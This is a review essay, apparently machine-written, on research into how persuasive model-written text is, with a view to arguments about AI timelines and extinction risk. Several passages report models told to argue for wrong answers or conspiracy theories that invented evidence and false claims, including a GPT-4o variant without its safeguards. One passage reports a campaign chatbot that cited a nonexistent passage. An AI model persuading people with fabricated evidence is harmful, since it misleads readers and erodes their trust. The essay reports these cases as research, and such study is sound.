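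On both readings, model-written text persuades mostly through the claims it makes, or appears to make, rather than through its fluency. That weakens the case that polish alone misleads people. But a writer who wants only better wording may also get new claims, such as the statistics and expert opinions in the heavy users' essays that Abdulhai and colleagues studied.

### Changing the wording and keeping the facts

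Comparisons of models' writing style with people's have given mixed results. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found that a model wrote with more confidence and fewer hedges than human persuaders competing for money. In the 2026 study, models used fewer hedges than people but also fewer words of strong emphasis, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce the models' lead in persuasion. Since the models and the people also made different claims, neither study isolates the effect of wording. Three other research groups have come closer to isolating it by starting from a text or set of reasons that a person supplied.

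#### Simpler summaries of science

*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared the short statements in which scientists explain the significance of their papers in the journal *PNAS* with statements GPT-4 wrote from the papers' abstracts. GPT-4 was instructed to make its statements understandable to scientists in other fields. Its statements used more common words than the scientists' did and were easier to read. A model can therefore write more simply than specialists when asked, even though machine-written prose is often dense.

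In the first experiment, 274 people read statements from five papers. On a seven-point scale, they rated the writers of GPT-4's versions as more credible (4.72 compared with 4.47) and more trustworthy (4.70 compared with 4.42), but slightly less intelligent. In the second experiment, which used 20 papers and 250 people, the differences in credibility and trustworthiness shrank to less than 0.1 and were no longer statistically significant. The first result may have depended on the choice of papers, which Markowitz had picked because the two versions differed most in their use of common words.

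Readers of the simpler versions wrote more accurate summaries of the research, according to the two models that graded them. If those grades are right, the new wording mainly helped people understand. But participants never said whether they believed the findings, so the experiments can't show whether ease of reading made a weak result more convincing. GPT-4 also worked from the abstract rather than the scientists' own statement, so it may have included different facts.

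#### Edited complaints to banks

A series of experiments on consumer complaints controlled the factual content more tightly. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, took 20 complaints that customers had sent to a US regulator about banks and other financial firms. They had ChatGPT edit each one to make it clearer, more coherent or more professional while keeping the facts the same. Participants imagined handling complaints for a firm and rated how likely they would be to offer money, from 1 to 7.

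Editing raised the rating by 0.31 among 301 ordinary participants and by 0.32 among 303 people who had worked in finance. In both experiments the edited complaints were longer than the originals, which might have made them look more thorough. In a third experiment, with 406 people who had worked in finance, the researchers matched the lengths and asked ChatGPT only to improve clarity. Editing then raised the rating by 0.17, with a plausible range from 0.04 to 0.31. Editing for clarity alone had raised it by 0.26 in the first experiment, so length may account for part of the effect, though the third experiment also used different complaints.

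If 1 on the scale means 0% and 7 means 100%, as with the trivia ratings, the edits in the first experiment raised the average from about 44% to 49%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1.2. From the same starting point, the length-matched edits would have a ratio of about 1.1, which is similar to the effect of clearer print and smaller than that of repetition.

In an earlier test by Shin and colleagues, participants read unedited complaints from before ChatGPT existed and rated those that had won money from the firm 0.53 higher than those that had not. Length-matched editing thus made about a third as much difference as whatever separated successful complaints from unsuccessful ones. The 0.53 gap probably understates how much the merits of a case can matter, since firms may themselves have responded to good writing.

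There are also signs of an effect outside the laboratory. Among complaints made after ChatGPT's release, firms granted some form of relief in 49.3% of those that a detector classified as machine-written and 39.9% of those it classified as human-written. People who use a model may differ from people who don't, so Shin and colleagues used local differences in internet access and in the languages people speak at home to predict who would use one. They estimated that using a model raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the local differences affected relief only by changing who used a model. The differences did not predict relief before ChatGPT existed, which supports that assumption.

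These experiments are good tests of whether wording matters when the facts stay the same, but they don't show that wording misleads. A muddled complaint may hide a valid grievance, and a handler who understands it should be more willing to pay. The experiments didn't test whether participants understood both versions equally well, so they can't separate the effect of clarity from that of polish. The facts may also not have stayed quite the same, because an edit can keep every date and amount but drop a hedge. Finally, an offer of money doesn't necessarily reflect what a handler believes, because they might pay a well-spoken customer just to avoid trouble with the regulator.

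#### Political opinions in a model's words

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like reading a machine-written post. People in the UK listed their reasons for a political view as bullet points, then wrote their own paragraph. A model also wrote a paragraph for them, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

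Almost 8,000 other people then read some of these paragraphs, without any mention of AI, and rated the political proposals before and after. The model's paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the same writers' own paragraphs. The advantage was 2.9 points where the model had most changed readers' impressions of the text and its writer, but there was no significant advantage where it had changed them least.

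Part of the advantage may come from content. All the paragraphs in the persuasion test came from bullet points, so the model had to fill in the rest of the argument. Readers in the main study rated the models' paragraphs 23 points higher for informativeness but only 9.5 points higher for clarity. When a model only rewrote a finished paragraph, it changed readers' ratings about half as much as when it worked from bullet points. Röttger and colleagues didn't test whether those rewrites persuade anyone.

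The comparison between large and small changes has a similar problem. Models changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. Making a confused paragraph clear will add more persuasive power than rewriting a good one, and some of that gain may be warranted.

The models' paragraphs also gave readers a less accurate impression of the writers, which is harder to excuse as better communication. Accuracy was judged against the writers' descriptions of themselves, including how confident they said they were in their opinion. Writers seemed 7.8 points more confident on average, and 18.3 points more confident if their own paragraph had made them seem unsure. A reader who can't judge an argument about AI timelines may sensibly give more weight to an author who sounds sure of it. If the author is only 60% confident and the model makes them sound certain, that reader will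 give the argument too much weight, even if the model adds no new claims.

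## Experiments with a known right answer

Röttger and colleagues couldn't say whether readers' new political opinions were better than their old ones. When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether a change of opinion is an improvement. They can have a model argue for the right answer to some people and for the wrong answer to others, then compare how many people each argument persuades. The truth advantage is how much more persuasive the model is when it argues for the right answer.

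### Arguing for the right answer and the wrong one

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, gave Americans a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone. Others chatted about each question with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, knowing only that the partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human partners earned bonuses worth twice the basic fee. The table shows how often quiz takers ended up with the right answer.

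| Partner | Argued for the right answer | Argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |
| None (quiz taken alone) | 70% | 70% |

The model raised accuracy more than people did when it argued for the right answer, and lowered it more when it argued for a wrong one. Its true arguments multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.0 and its false ones divided them by 1.9, so the two effects were almost the same size. The false arguments had a slightly larger effect in percentage points, but that difference wasn't significant, and accuracy had further to fall from 70% than to rise.

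The false arguments included invented evidence. Claude told one quiz taker that Darwin sailed on the *Endeavour* and that people associated him with the *Beagle* because he had written about beagles.

Quiz takers also became more confident without becoming more accurate. Their average confidence was 67% when they worked alone and 79% when they talked with the model. Because the model argued for the wrong answer about half the time, their accuracy with it was about 69% across all questions, slightly lower than that of people working alone.

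The later version of this paper, by Liu and colleagues, includes a second study that used the model DeepSeek v3. On the questions used in both studies, quiz takers chose the wrong answer 35% of the time when DeepSeek argued for it and 40% when Claude did, a difference that could be due to chance.

Conspiracy theories are closer to public argument than trivia is, because people care about them and can't settle them by remembering a fact. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued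 against. The standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the two directions was not significant in either study.

Average belief started at about 55, so a rise of 13.6 points multiplied the odds by about 1.8. About a quarter of the checkable claims the first model made in support of the theories were false, so much of what moved people was not evidence. Participants still rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

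In a third study, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its case for the theories fell from 23% to 6%, and the increase in belief shrank to 4.6 points. Arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11 points. So the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues found applied only when the model argued for something probably false.

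The increase was smaller partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations. But belief still rose when the model did argue for it using mostly true claims. An essay on AGI can likewise mislead through its choice of facts alone.

The fourth study used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Whether a model will mislead people on request therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it.

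### What people learn about an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people stop trusting an adviser who keeps getting things wrong. They used 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. Participants working alone did no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. On the first four, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. Only some participants found out the right answer after each conversation.

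On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then switched to the adviser's answer. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, which also had human advisers.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Helpful model | Mixed model | Unhelpful model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
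| 2 | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Participant sure and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Participant sure, right half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

In the second experiment, the model lost no influence after being wrong four times in a row. The third is a better test, because it assigned feedback at random and used the question that each participant had been most confidently right about. Participants were 95% sure of their answer on average, and only about 3% would have switched by chance. Among those who got no feedback, 48% gave up the right answer when the model had always been wrong, and 38% did when it had always been right, but the difference wasn't significant.

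The 67% is less reassuring than it looks. The model argued for the wrong answer on every fifth question in that experiment, so these participants had learned to trust a model with a perfect record and then let it persuade them to abandon something they knew. Feedback taught them which adviser to trust but not how to judge its arguments. Similarly, if a writer's short-range forecasts about AI came true, readers could come to believe that writer's claims about extinction, even though the forecasts do little to support them.

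Participants often noticed that the model was unreliable but didn't fully act on it. In the first experiment, they rated the unhelpful model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them accepted its answer to the last question. If an adviser is always wrong on questions with two possible answers, it makes sense to pick the other answer. In the third experiment, participants without feedback also resisted many of the falsehoods on the earlier questions. When the model disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But rejecting its false claims didn't make them warier of the model later.

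Trust in the model was high from the start. On the first question in the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. But Schoenegger and colleagues found a sign that the effect wears off. Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, even though quiz takers didn't learn the right answers until the end.

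This trust is reasonable. GPT-4.5 could answer the questions correctly when nobody told it to mislead, so deferring to it would usually have improved participants' answers. The experiments exploited this habit of deferring, which works well for physics puzzles, but no model has a comparable record of predicting when AGI will arrive.

The explanations mattered as well as the source. In the third experiment, 17% of participants who got only a one-line message stating the adviser's answer switched on the last question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. But a conversation adds reasons, length, a chance to ask questions and fluent prose all at once. None of the experiments in this section isolates the effect of fluent prose, so they can't show how much of the persuasion is due to it.

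### When the truth has an advantage

Jones and colleagues expected true claims to be more persuasive, but found no such effect on the last question in their first two experiments. They then pooled questions from all four experiments, keeping only those where the adviser's record couldn't explain the result. Models persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood.

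The advantage depended on how confident people initially were. The researchers estimated it at about 1 percentage point for someone 50% confident in their answer and 17 points for someone 90% confident. Nearly all of it came from people whose initial answer was right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's chance of changing their minds fell from 82% to 60%. For people whose initial answer was wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

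Knowing the answer gives some protection, but few participants knew it. They gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Participants who rated themselves experts in the subject were no better protected. Those who said they like to think hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

There was no truth advantage with one-line messages, which suggests that the advantage comes from testing a claim in conversation. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day ten. The right answer is day nine, and GPT-4.5 gave up 54% of the time when it had to argue for day five. A falsehood is hard to defend when simple arithmetic refutes it, but arguments about AI timelines rarely depend on anything so easy to check.

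In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when defending true answers and 33% when defending false ones. GPT-5's rates were 78% and 63%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Much of the human gap came from advisers who had to argue against their own answer. When they argued for their own answer, the gap was 56% to 43%, which could be due to chance. People seem to be bad at arguing for what they don't believe, but the writer of a sincere and mistaken essay on AI risk believes the argument.

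The model's advantage may come from arguing for its usual answer rather than for the true one, since the two were the same on these questions. If so, machine-written prose would favour whatever models tend to say about AI, whether or not it is right.

Costello and colleagues also found a truth advantage in large belief changes and in what people were willing to say in public. In the first study, arguing against a conspiracy theory changed belief by at least 40 points in 16% of people, while arguing for one did so in 7%. In the fourth study, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points when the models argued against it. It rose by only 4 to 9 points when Claude, Grok and Gemini argued for it, and none of these increases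 was significant.

People may be more careful about what they post than about what they believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. This caution would limit how far a misled reader spreads an error. It is probably weaker for AI timelines, since nobody can check for years whether AGI will arrive in 2035.

### Forecasts made with a model's help

AI timelines are forecasts, so experiments with forecasting questions are the closest comparison. A third of Schoenegger and colleagues' questions were about events two weeks away, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would be higher. Nobody knew the answers yet, so the persuaders received the recent trend and had to argue that it would or wouldn't continue. The trend continued for 14 of the 18 questions.

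The researchers didn't report the forecasts separately, but the results with and without them allow a rough estimate. Across all questions, the model raised accuracy by 12.2 points or lowered it by 15.1. Leaving out the forecasts, the figures were about 14 and 19. The effects on forecasts alone must then have been roughly:

raised accuracy: 3 × 12.2 − 2 × 14 ≈ 9 points

lowered accuracy: 3 × 15.1 − 2 × 19 ≈ 7 points

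These effects are smaller than those on factual questions, as expected when the persuader doesn't know the answer either. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest a model can improve or worsen short-range forecasts depending on which side it argues.

Forecasters may benefit from a model designed to assist instead of persuade, even if it has flaws. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with access to an LLM. One assistant had instructions to follow the methods of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records, and another had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates, meaning how often similar events happen. Both improved accuracy by between 24% and 28% compared with a control group. Without one question that had an outsized influence on the results, the superforecasting assistant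 improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

This result doesn't show that bad advice helps. The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts, so the benefit could have come from using a more capable model or from having any reasonable number to start from. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism. An overconfident assistant can also favor the correct outcome on most questions, unlike a persuader told to defend a wrong answer.

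Models have become much better since that experiment, and later research has asked whether people still add anything to a model's forecasts. At the end of 2025, *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* described the evidence as mixed. Some studies had found LLM accuracy close to or above that of humans, but human experts still led clearly in a public tournament. In a tournament on business ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining the best expert's predictions with the best model's was no better than using the model alone. The researchers combined the predictions afterwards, so this result is only weak evidence about people who talk a forecast through with a model.

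What helps each forecaster can still harm the group. Averaging many forecasts works because independent errors partly cancel, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI assistance as a single authoritative source that many forecasters consult in private. Suppose that 100 people make independent forecasts with a typical error of 10 points each. The typical error of their average is 1 point. Now suppose that a model halves each person's independent error to 5 points but gives them all a shared error of 5. Each person's typical error falls to about 7 points, while the error of the average rises to about 5:

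individual: √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1

average of 100: √(5² + (5/10)²) ≈ 5.0

These numbers are invented, and in 2024 Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that their assistants made the crowd less accurate. But the example shows how surveys of AI timelines could become less reliable even if every respondent became a better forecaster.

### From quiz answers to AI timelines

Readers of arguments about AI are mostly like the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment who got no feedback and did not learn to distrust a bad adviser. The participants who did get feedback got it under ideal conditions, within minutes and from a source they had no reason to doubt, and they knew they were dealing with the same adviser each time. Readers can't easily trace failed predictions to one model when its posts appear under many names. Newcomers to the subject are also likely to be unsure of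 their views, and the truth had almost no advantage when people were unsure.

Several features of the experiments weaken this comparison. The models had instructions to defend false answers, while most people who write about AI with a model's help want it to defend what they believe. Jones and colleagues didn't pay participants for being right, and they measured opinions straight after each conversation, when persuasion is strongest. Few people are attached to their views about sourdough, so someone with a settled view of AI risk would probably be harder to persuade. That resistance would also make their mistakes harder to correct.

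The biggest difference from public debate is that the experiments had no critics to reply. A published essay on AI timelines may attract critics, who can point out invented statistics and missing evidence. Costello and colleagues found that such replies can work very well. After the model in the first study had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to 6 points below its level before the experiment.

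Readers of essays rarely get a correction like that. It came immediately, reached everyone who had seen the original argument, and had the authority of researchers who knew which side was false. Even a critic who shows that a statistic in an essay on AGI is made up can't tell readers when AGI will arrive. Readers who see both the essay and the criticism still have to choose between two well-written arguments. None of these experiments had two models argue opposite sides on equal terms.

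## Experiments and surveys on what people believe about AI

The quizzes and puzzles in those experiments had known answers. Nobody knows the chance that AI will cause human extinction, so studies of beliefs about AI can't show whether readers ended up closer to the truth. Researchers can still test whether beliefs respond to the strength of an argument or to things that shouldn't matter, such as wording or whether the reader answers by typing a number or pressing a button.

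### Essays and short arguments

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes Scott Alexander's 2016 experiment on about 3,000 readers of his blog. Four essays argued that advanced AI could be dangerous, and a fifth, on whether we live in a simulation, served as a control. Alexander assigned the essays by the last digit of each reader's birth date and removed the authors' names. Concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a 1-to-10 scale, and about two thirds of the effect remained a month later. Part of the rise may have been politeness. One commenter suggested that people endorse a claim more readily when someone they like is trying to persuade them of it.

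The four essays on AI differed a good deal in style, but their effects did not differ significantly. Lyle Cantor, who wrote one of them, said it was about a fifth as long as the others. Several commenters found it dry, wordy or too academic, while another thought its mainstream tone would reassure people. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence against a large effect of style, because the essays also made different arguments, and a better argument could have made up for duller prose.

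Alexander also asked readers about separate steps of the argument. Their average rating of how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, and their rating for human-level AI before 2100 rose from 5.7 to 5.9. Some essays concentrated on particular steps, but there was little sign that they raised ratings for those steps more than the other essays did. Alexander suggests that readers who became more worried in general may have raised all their answers. If so, they were responding more to an overall impression, which polished prose could easily affect, than to particular reasons. The data were too noisy to settle this.

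Shorter arguments had smaller effects. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four informal polls of about 570 Americans by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, then read one argument and estimated it again. In the largest poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Starting from the overall average of 24%, that is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1.07.

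In the first poll, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument, and the direction of the change in estimates reversed, with 21 people lowering theirs, 7 raising them and 12 leaving them unchanged. One argument listed by AI Impacts is that humans dominate other species because of their superior abilities, so an AI with abilities superior to ours would dominate us. One reply is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them.

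A successful reply to an argument should leave readers about where they started. Those who ended up lower may have reasonably concluded that the case for AI risk was weaker than they had assumed, or they may have given too much weight to whatever they read last. The poll was too small and informal to show which. But if objections have this much influence, an editor that removes them from an essay can change the direction in which it moves readers. GPT-5 mini made a similar change to a student's essay in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues.

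AI Impacts also included a control argument, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. The poll presented it, like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. All eleven had average ratings between 2 and 3 out of 5, so small differences could have decided the ranking. Still, changes in participants' estimates seem to have tracked the quality of the arguments slightly better than their ratings did, since the arguments that AI Impacts considered weakest were roughly the ones that raised estimates least. Asking readers how convincing they found a text may therefore be a poor way to measure its effect on their beliefs.

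The worst argument at raising estimates was an appeal to expert opinion, which surprised AI Impacts because people use it so often in public. The argument was that experts put a substantial probability, such as 5%, on extinction or a similar disaster. It was meant as a warning, but the median participant had started at 11%, so it gave most participants a good reason to worry less. As a commenter noted, people may simply have moved towards the experts' number.

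The answer format also affected people's estimates. Participants who chose from buttons showing ranges gave substantially lower first estimates than those who typed a number or used a slider, perhaps because the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Those who used the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same point twice. Because the format can change an estimate this much, a shift of one or two points may not reflect a change of belief.

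How well a message motivates people is separate from how much it changes their estimates. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. A campaign that used such results to choose its arguments would be selecting them for their appeal, regardless of the evidence for each risk.

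### A talk at Harvard

A live event seems to have had a larger effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, followed by a moderated conversation of about 35 minutes and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

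The medians make the change sound larger than it was. The survey offered seven ranges, and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%. The median can move from one range to the next when only a few people change their answers. Most of the audience (61%) gave the same answer both times, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The survey had no control group, and people who had just heard the speaker may have felt some pressure to agree.

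The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is roughly what should happen if people count each argument once. Someone who already knew Soares's case had little reason to change their estimate on hearing it again, and familiarity wasn't clearly related to people's estimates before the event. But newcomers are also least able to spot a weak step in an argument. Their confidence in their answers rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Scharrer and colleagues found a similar rise among laypeople who read popular science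 articles. The survey can't show how much of the newcomers' new confidence was justified.

The moderator, Greg Kestin, had collected counterarguments in advance and put them to Soares. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Estimates still rose, unlike in the AI Impacts poll that listed counterarguments. Soares could answer each objection, while participants in the poll read the objections last and saw no reply.

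### Experts who already disagree

People who know the arguments well hardly change their views, even after weeks of discussion. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. Eleven were sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and eleven were domain experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

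The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In percentage points, the concerned group moved 250 times as far. In odds, the two groups moved by similar factors:

concerned: (0.20 / 0.80) / (0.25 / 0.75) = 0.75

sceptics: (0.0012 / 0.9988) / (0.0010 / 0.9990) ≈ 1.2

The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end. Not all of this change came from argument. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

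Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Differences over the near future don't explain much of it either. One of the study's best test questions, about evaluations of whether AI systems can operate on their own, would close the gap by only about 5% on average once the answer is known in 2030. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 30% and 40% for AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

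These different starting points make it hard to say how much an essay should change a reader's mind. If one reader thinks arguments with many steps are nearly worthless as forecasts and another takes them seriously, the same essay has a different likelihood ratio for each.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) tries to make such disputes easier to examine by breaking arguments about AI risk into their premises. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. The paper traces this view partly to his forecast that an AI trying to persuade someone will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. LeCun also points out that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Readers can check the historical claim but not the forecast, although flowing prose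 can make the two look equally well supported.

Readers can't yet use track records to choose between the camps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people had made in 2022. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall.

The Forecasting Research Institute also questions a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers views on when AGI will arrive, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Panels like this can record how beliefs change over time, but they can't separate the effect of a persuasive essay from that of a new model the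 panellists have tried.

Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and tested whether a text could change their minds. Each read one of four passages, chosen at random: a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning by Bill Joy that dealt mostly with technologies other than AI, or, as a baseline, a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not significantly, and the passages had similar effects. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

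The survey also found that experts' opinions cluster. Some saw AI as a tool that people can switch off, while others saw future AI as an agent that may resist control. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. It could also be that people who are already worried are more likely to read that research.

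Settled views like these would limit any harm from fluent prose, because an expert who barely changes their mind after weeks of argument is unlikely to switch sides because of a fluent essay.

### The same facts in different words

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording alone affects beliefs about AI. They edited published articles into two versions with the same substance, one using anthropomorphic language, which describes AI in human terms, and one avoiding it. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Half of the packets of edited articles dealt with language models and half with recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films.

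Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Another group read unedited articles about the catastrophic dangers of AI, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, the researchers had 815 participants, 97 of them in the Doomsday group.

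The human-like wording had no substantial effect. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios for comparing two hypotheses, and these favoured an absent or small effect. The Doomsday packet shifted people's views substantially, so a single reading session can change beliefs about AI, and the survey could detect such a change.

These results do not establish that people respond to substance and ignore style. The Doomsday articles made different claims from the others and used more dramatic language, with phrases such as "with the clock ticking", so their effect could have come from the evidence, the tone or both. The four edited packets were neutral explanations, which gave readers no conclusion to accept or reject. The reading test also removed the least attentive participants, who may be the ones most influenced by style.

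Hou and colleagues varied one feature of style, anthropomorphic language, while holding the content fixed. That is closer to the experiment this question needs than anything else in research on beliefs about AI. But anthropomorphic language is not the same as polish, and both versions came from professional articles, neither of them clumsy. No published study seems to have given people the same argument about AI timelines or AI risk in rough and polished prose, or to have varied the polish and the strength of the evidence separately.

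Frightening texts about AI do not seem to crowd out other concerns. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction makes people forget the damage AI does now. According to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, people who had read apocalyptic warnings still recognised present threats. An essay that exaggerates the risk of extinction may therefore distort readers' view of that risk without distorting their view of AI's other harms.

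### Language models that discuss AI

*We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*, a LessWrong post, presents an LLM chatbot that campaigners built to answer people's reasons for doubting that AI might kill everyone. Its creator judged about a third of its responses "basically perfect". The only evidence that it persuades people is ratings from users who chose to give them, on a scale whose highest rating was "completely changed my mind". Some users who gave it zero already agreed with it. The ratings can't show how many people changed their minds, because there was no control group and users weren't asked about their beliefs beforehand.

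A commenter on that post reported "conversion rates" of roughly 30 to 65% for opinion articles and videos about AI risk. Before and after people read or watched them, the researchers asked them to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counted anyone who added AI or moved it up the list. This measure was generous, because someone who has just read an article about AI will easily think of AI, and a person could also rank it third while considering it extremely unlikely.

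In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a discussion of the same chatbot on another forum, a user complained that the chatbot had cited a 69% figure from a survey of researchers, along with a passage that did not exist and links that did not work. The creator replied that the chatbot rarely discussed surveys, and that in the same conversation it had said most machine learning researchers do not think catastrophe is more likely than not. Another user asked whether the method depended on being right or could work equally well against vaccines. The creator thought it depended on being right, but kept the chatbot's instructions private because someone could alter them to argue for anything.

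#### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), the largest controlled experiment on conversations with LLMs about AI policy, asked the models to discuss rather than persuade. In it, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The conversations covered 65 policy proposals on twelve topics. Six of the topics concerned AI chatbots, including how human-like they should be and which sources they should cite. The rest covered voting, energy, taxes and benefits. As a control, a quarter of participants talked about travel instead.

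To judge whether the models' influence was good or bad, the researchers compared it with deliberative polls on the same proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens gives its opinions before and after reading balanced briefing material, discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts who disagree. They reasoned that people who disagree about policy can still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind, so a model's influence is more likely to be benign if it shifts opinion in the same directions as deliberation does.

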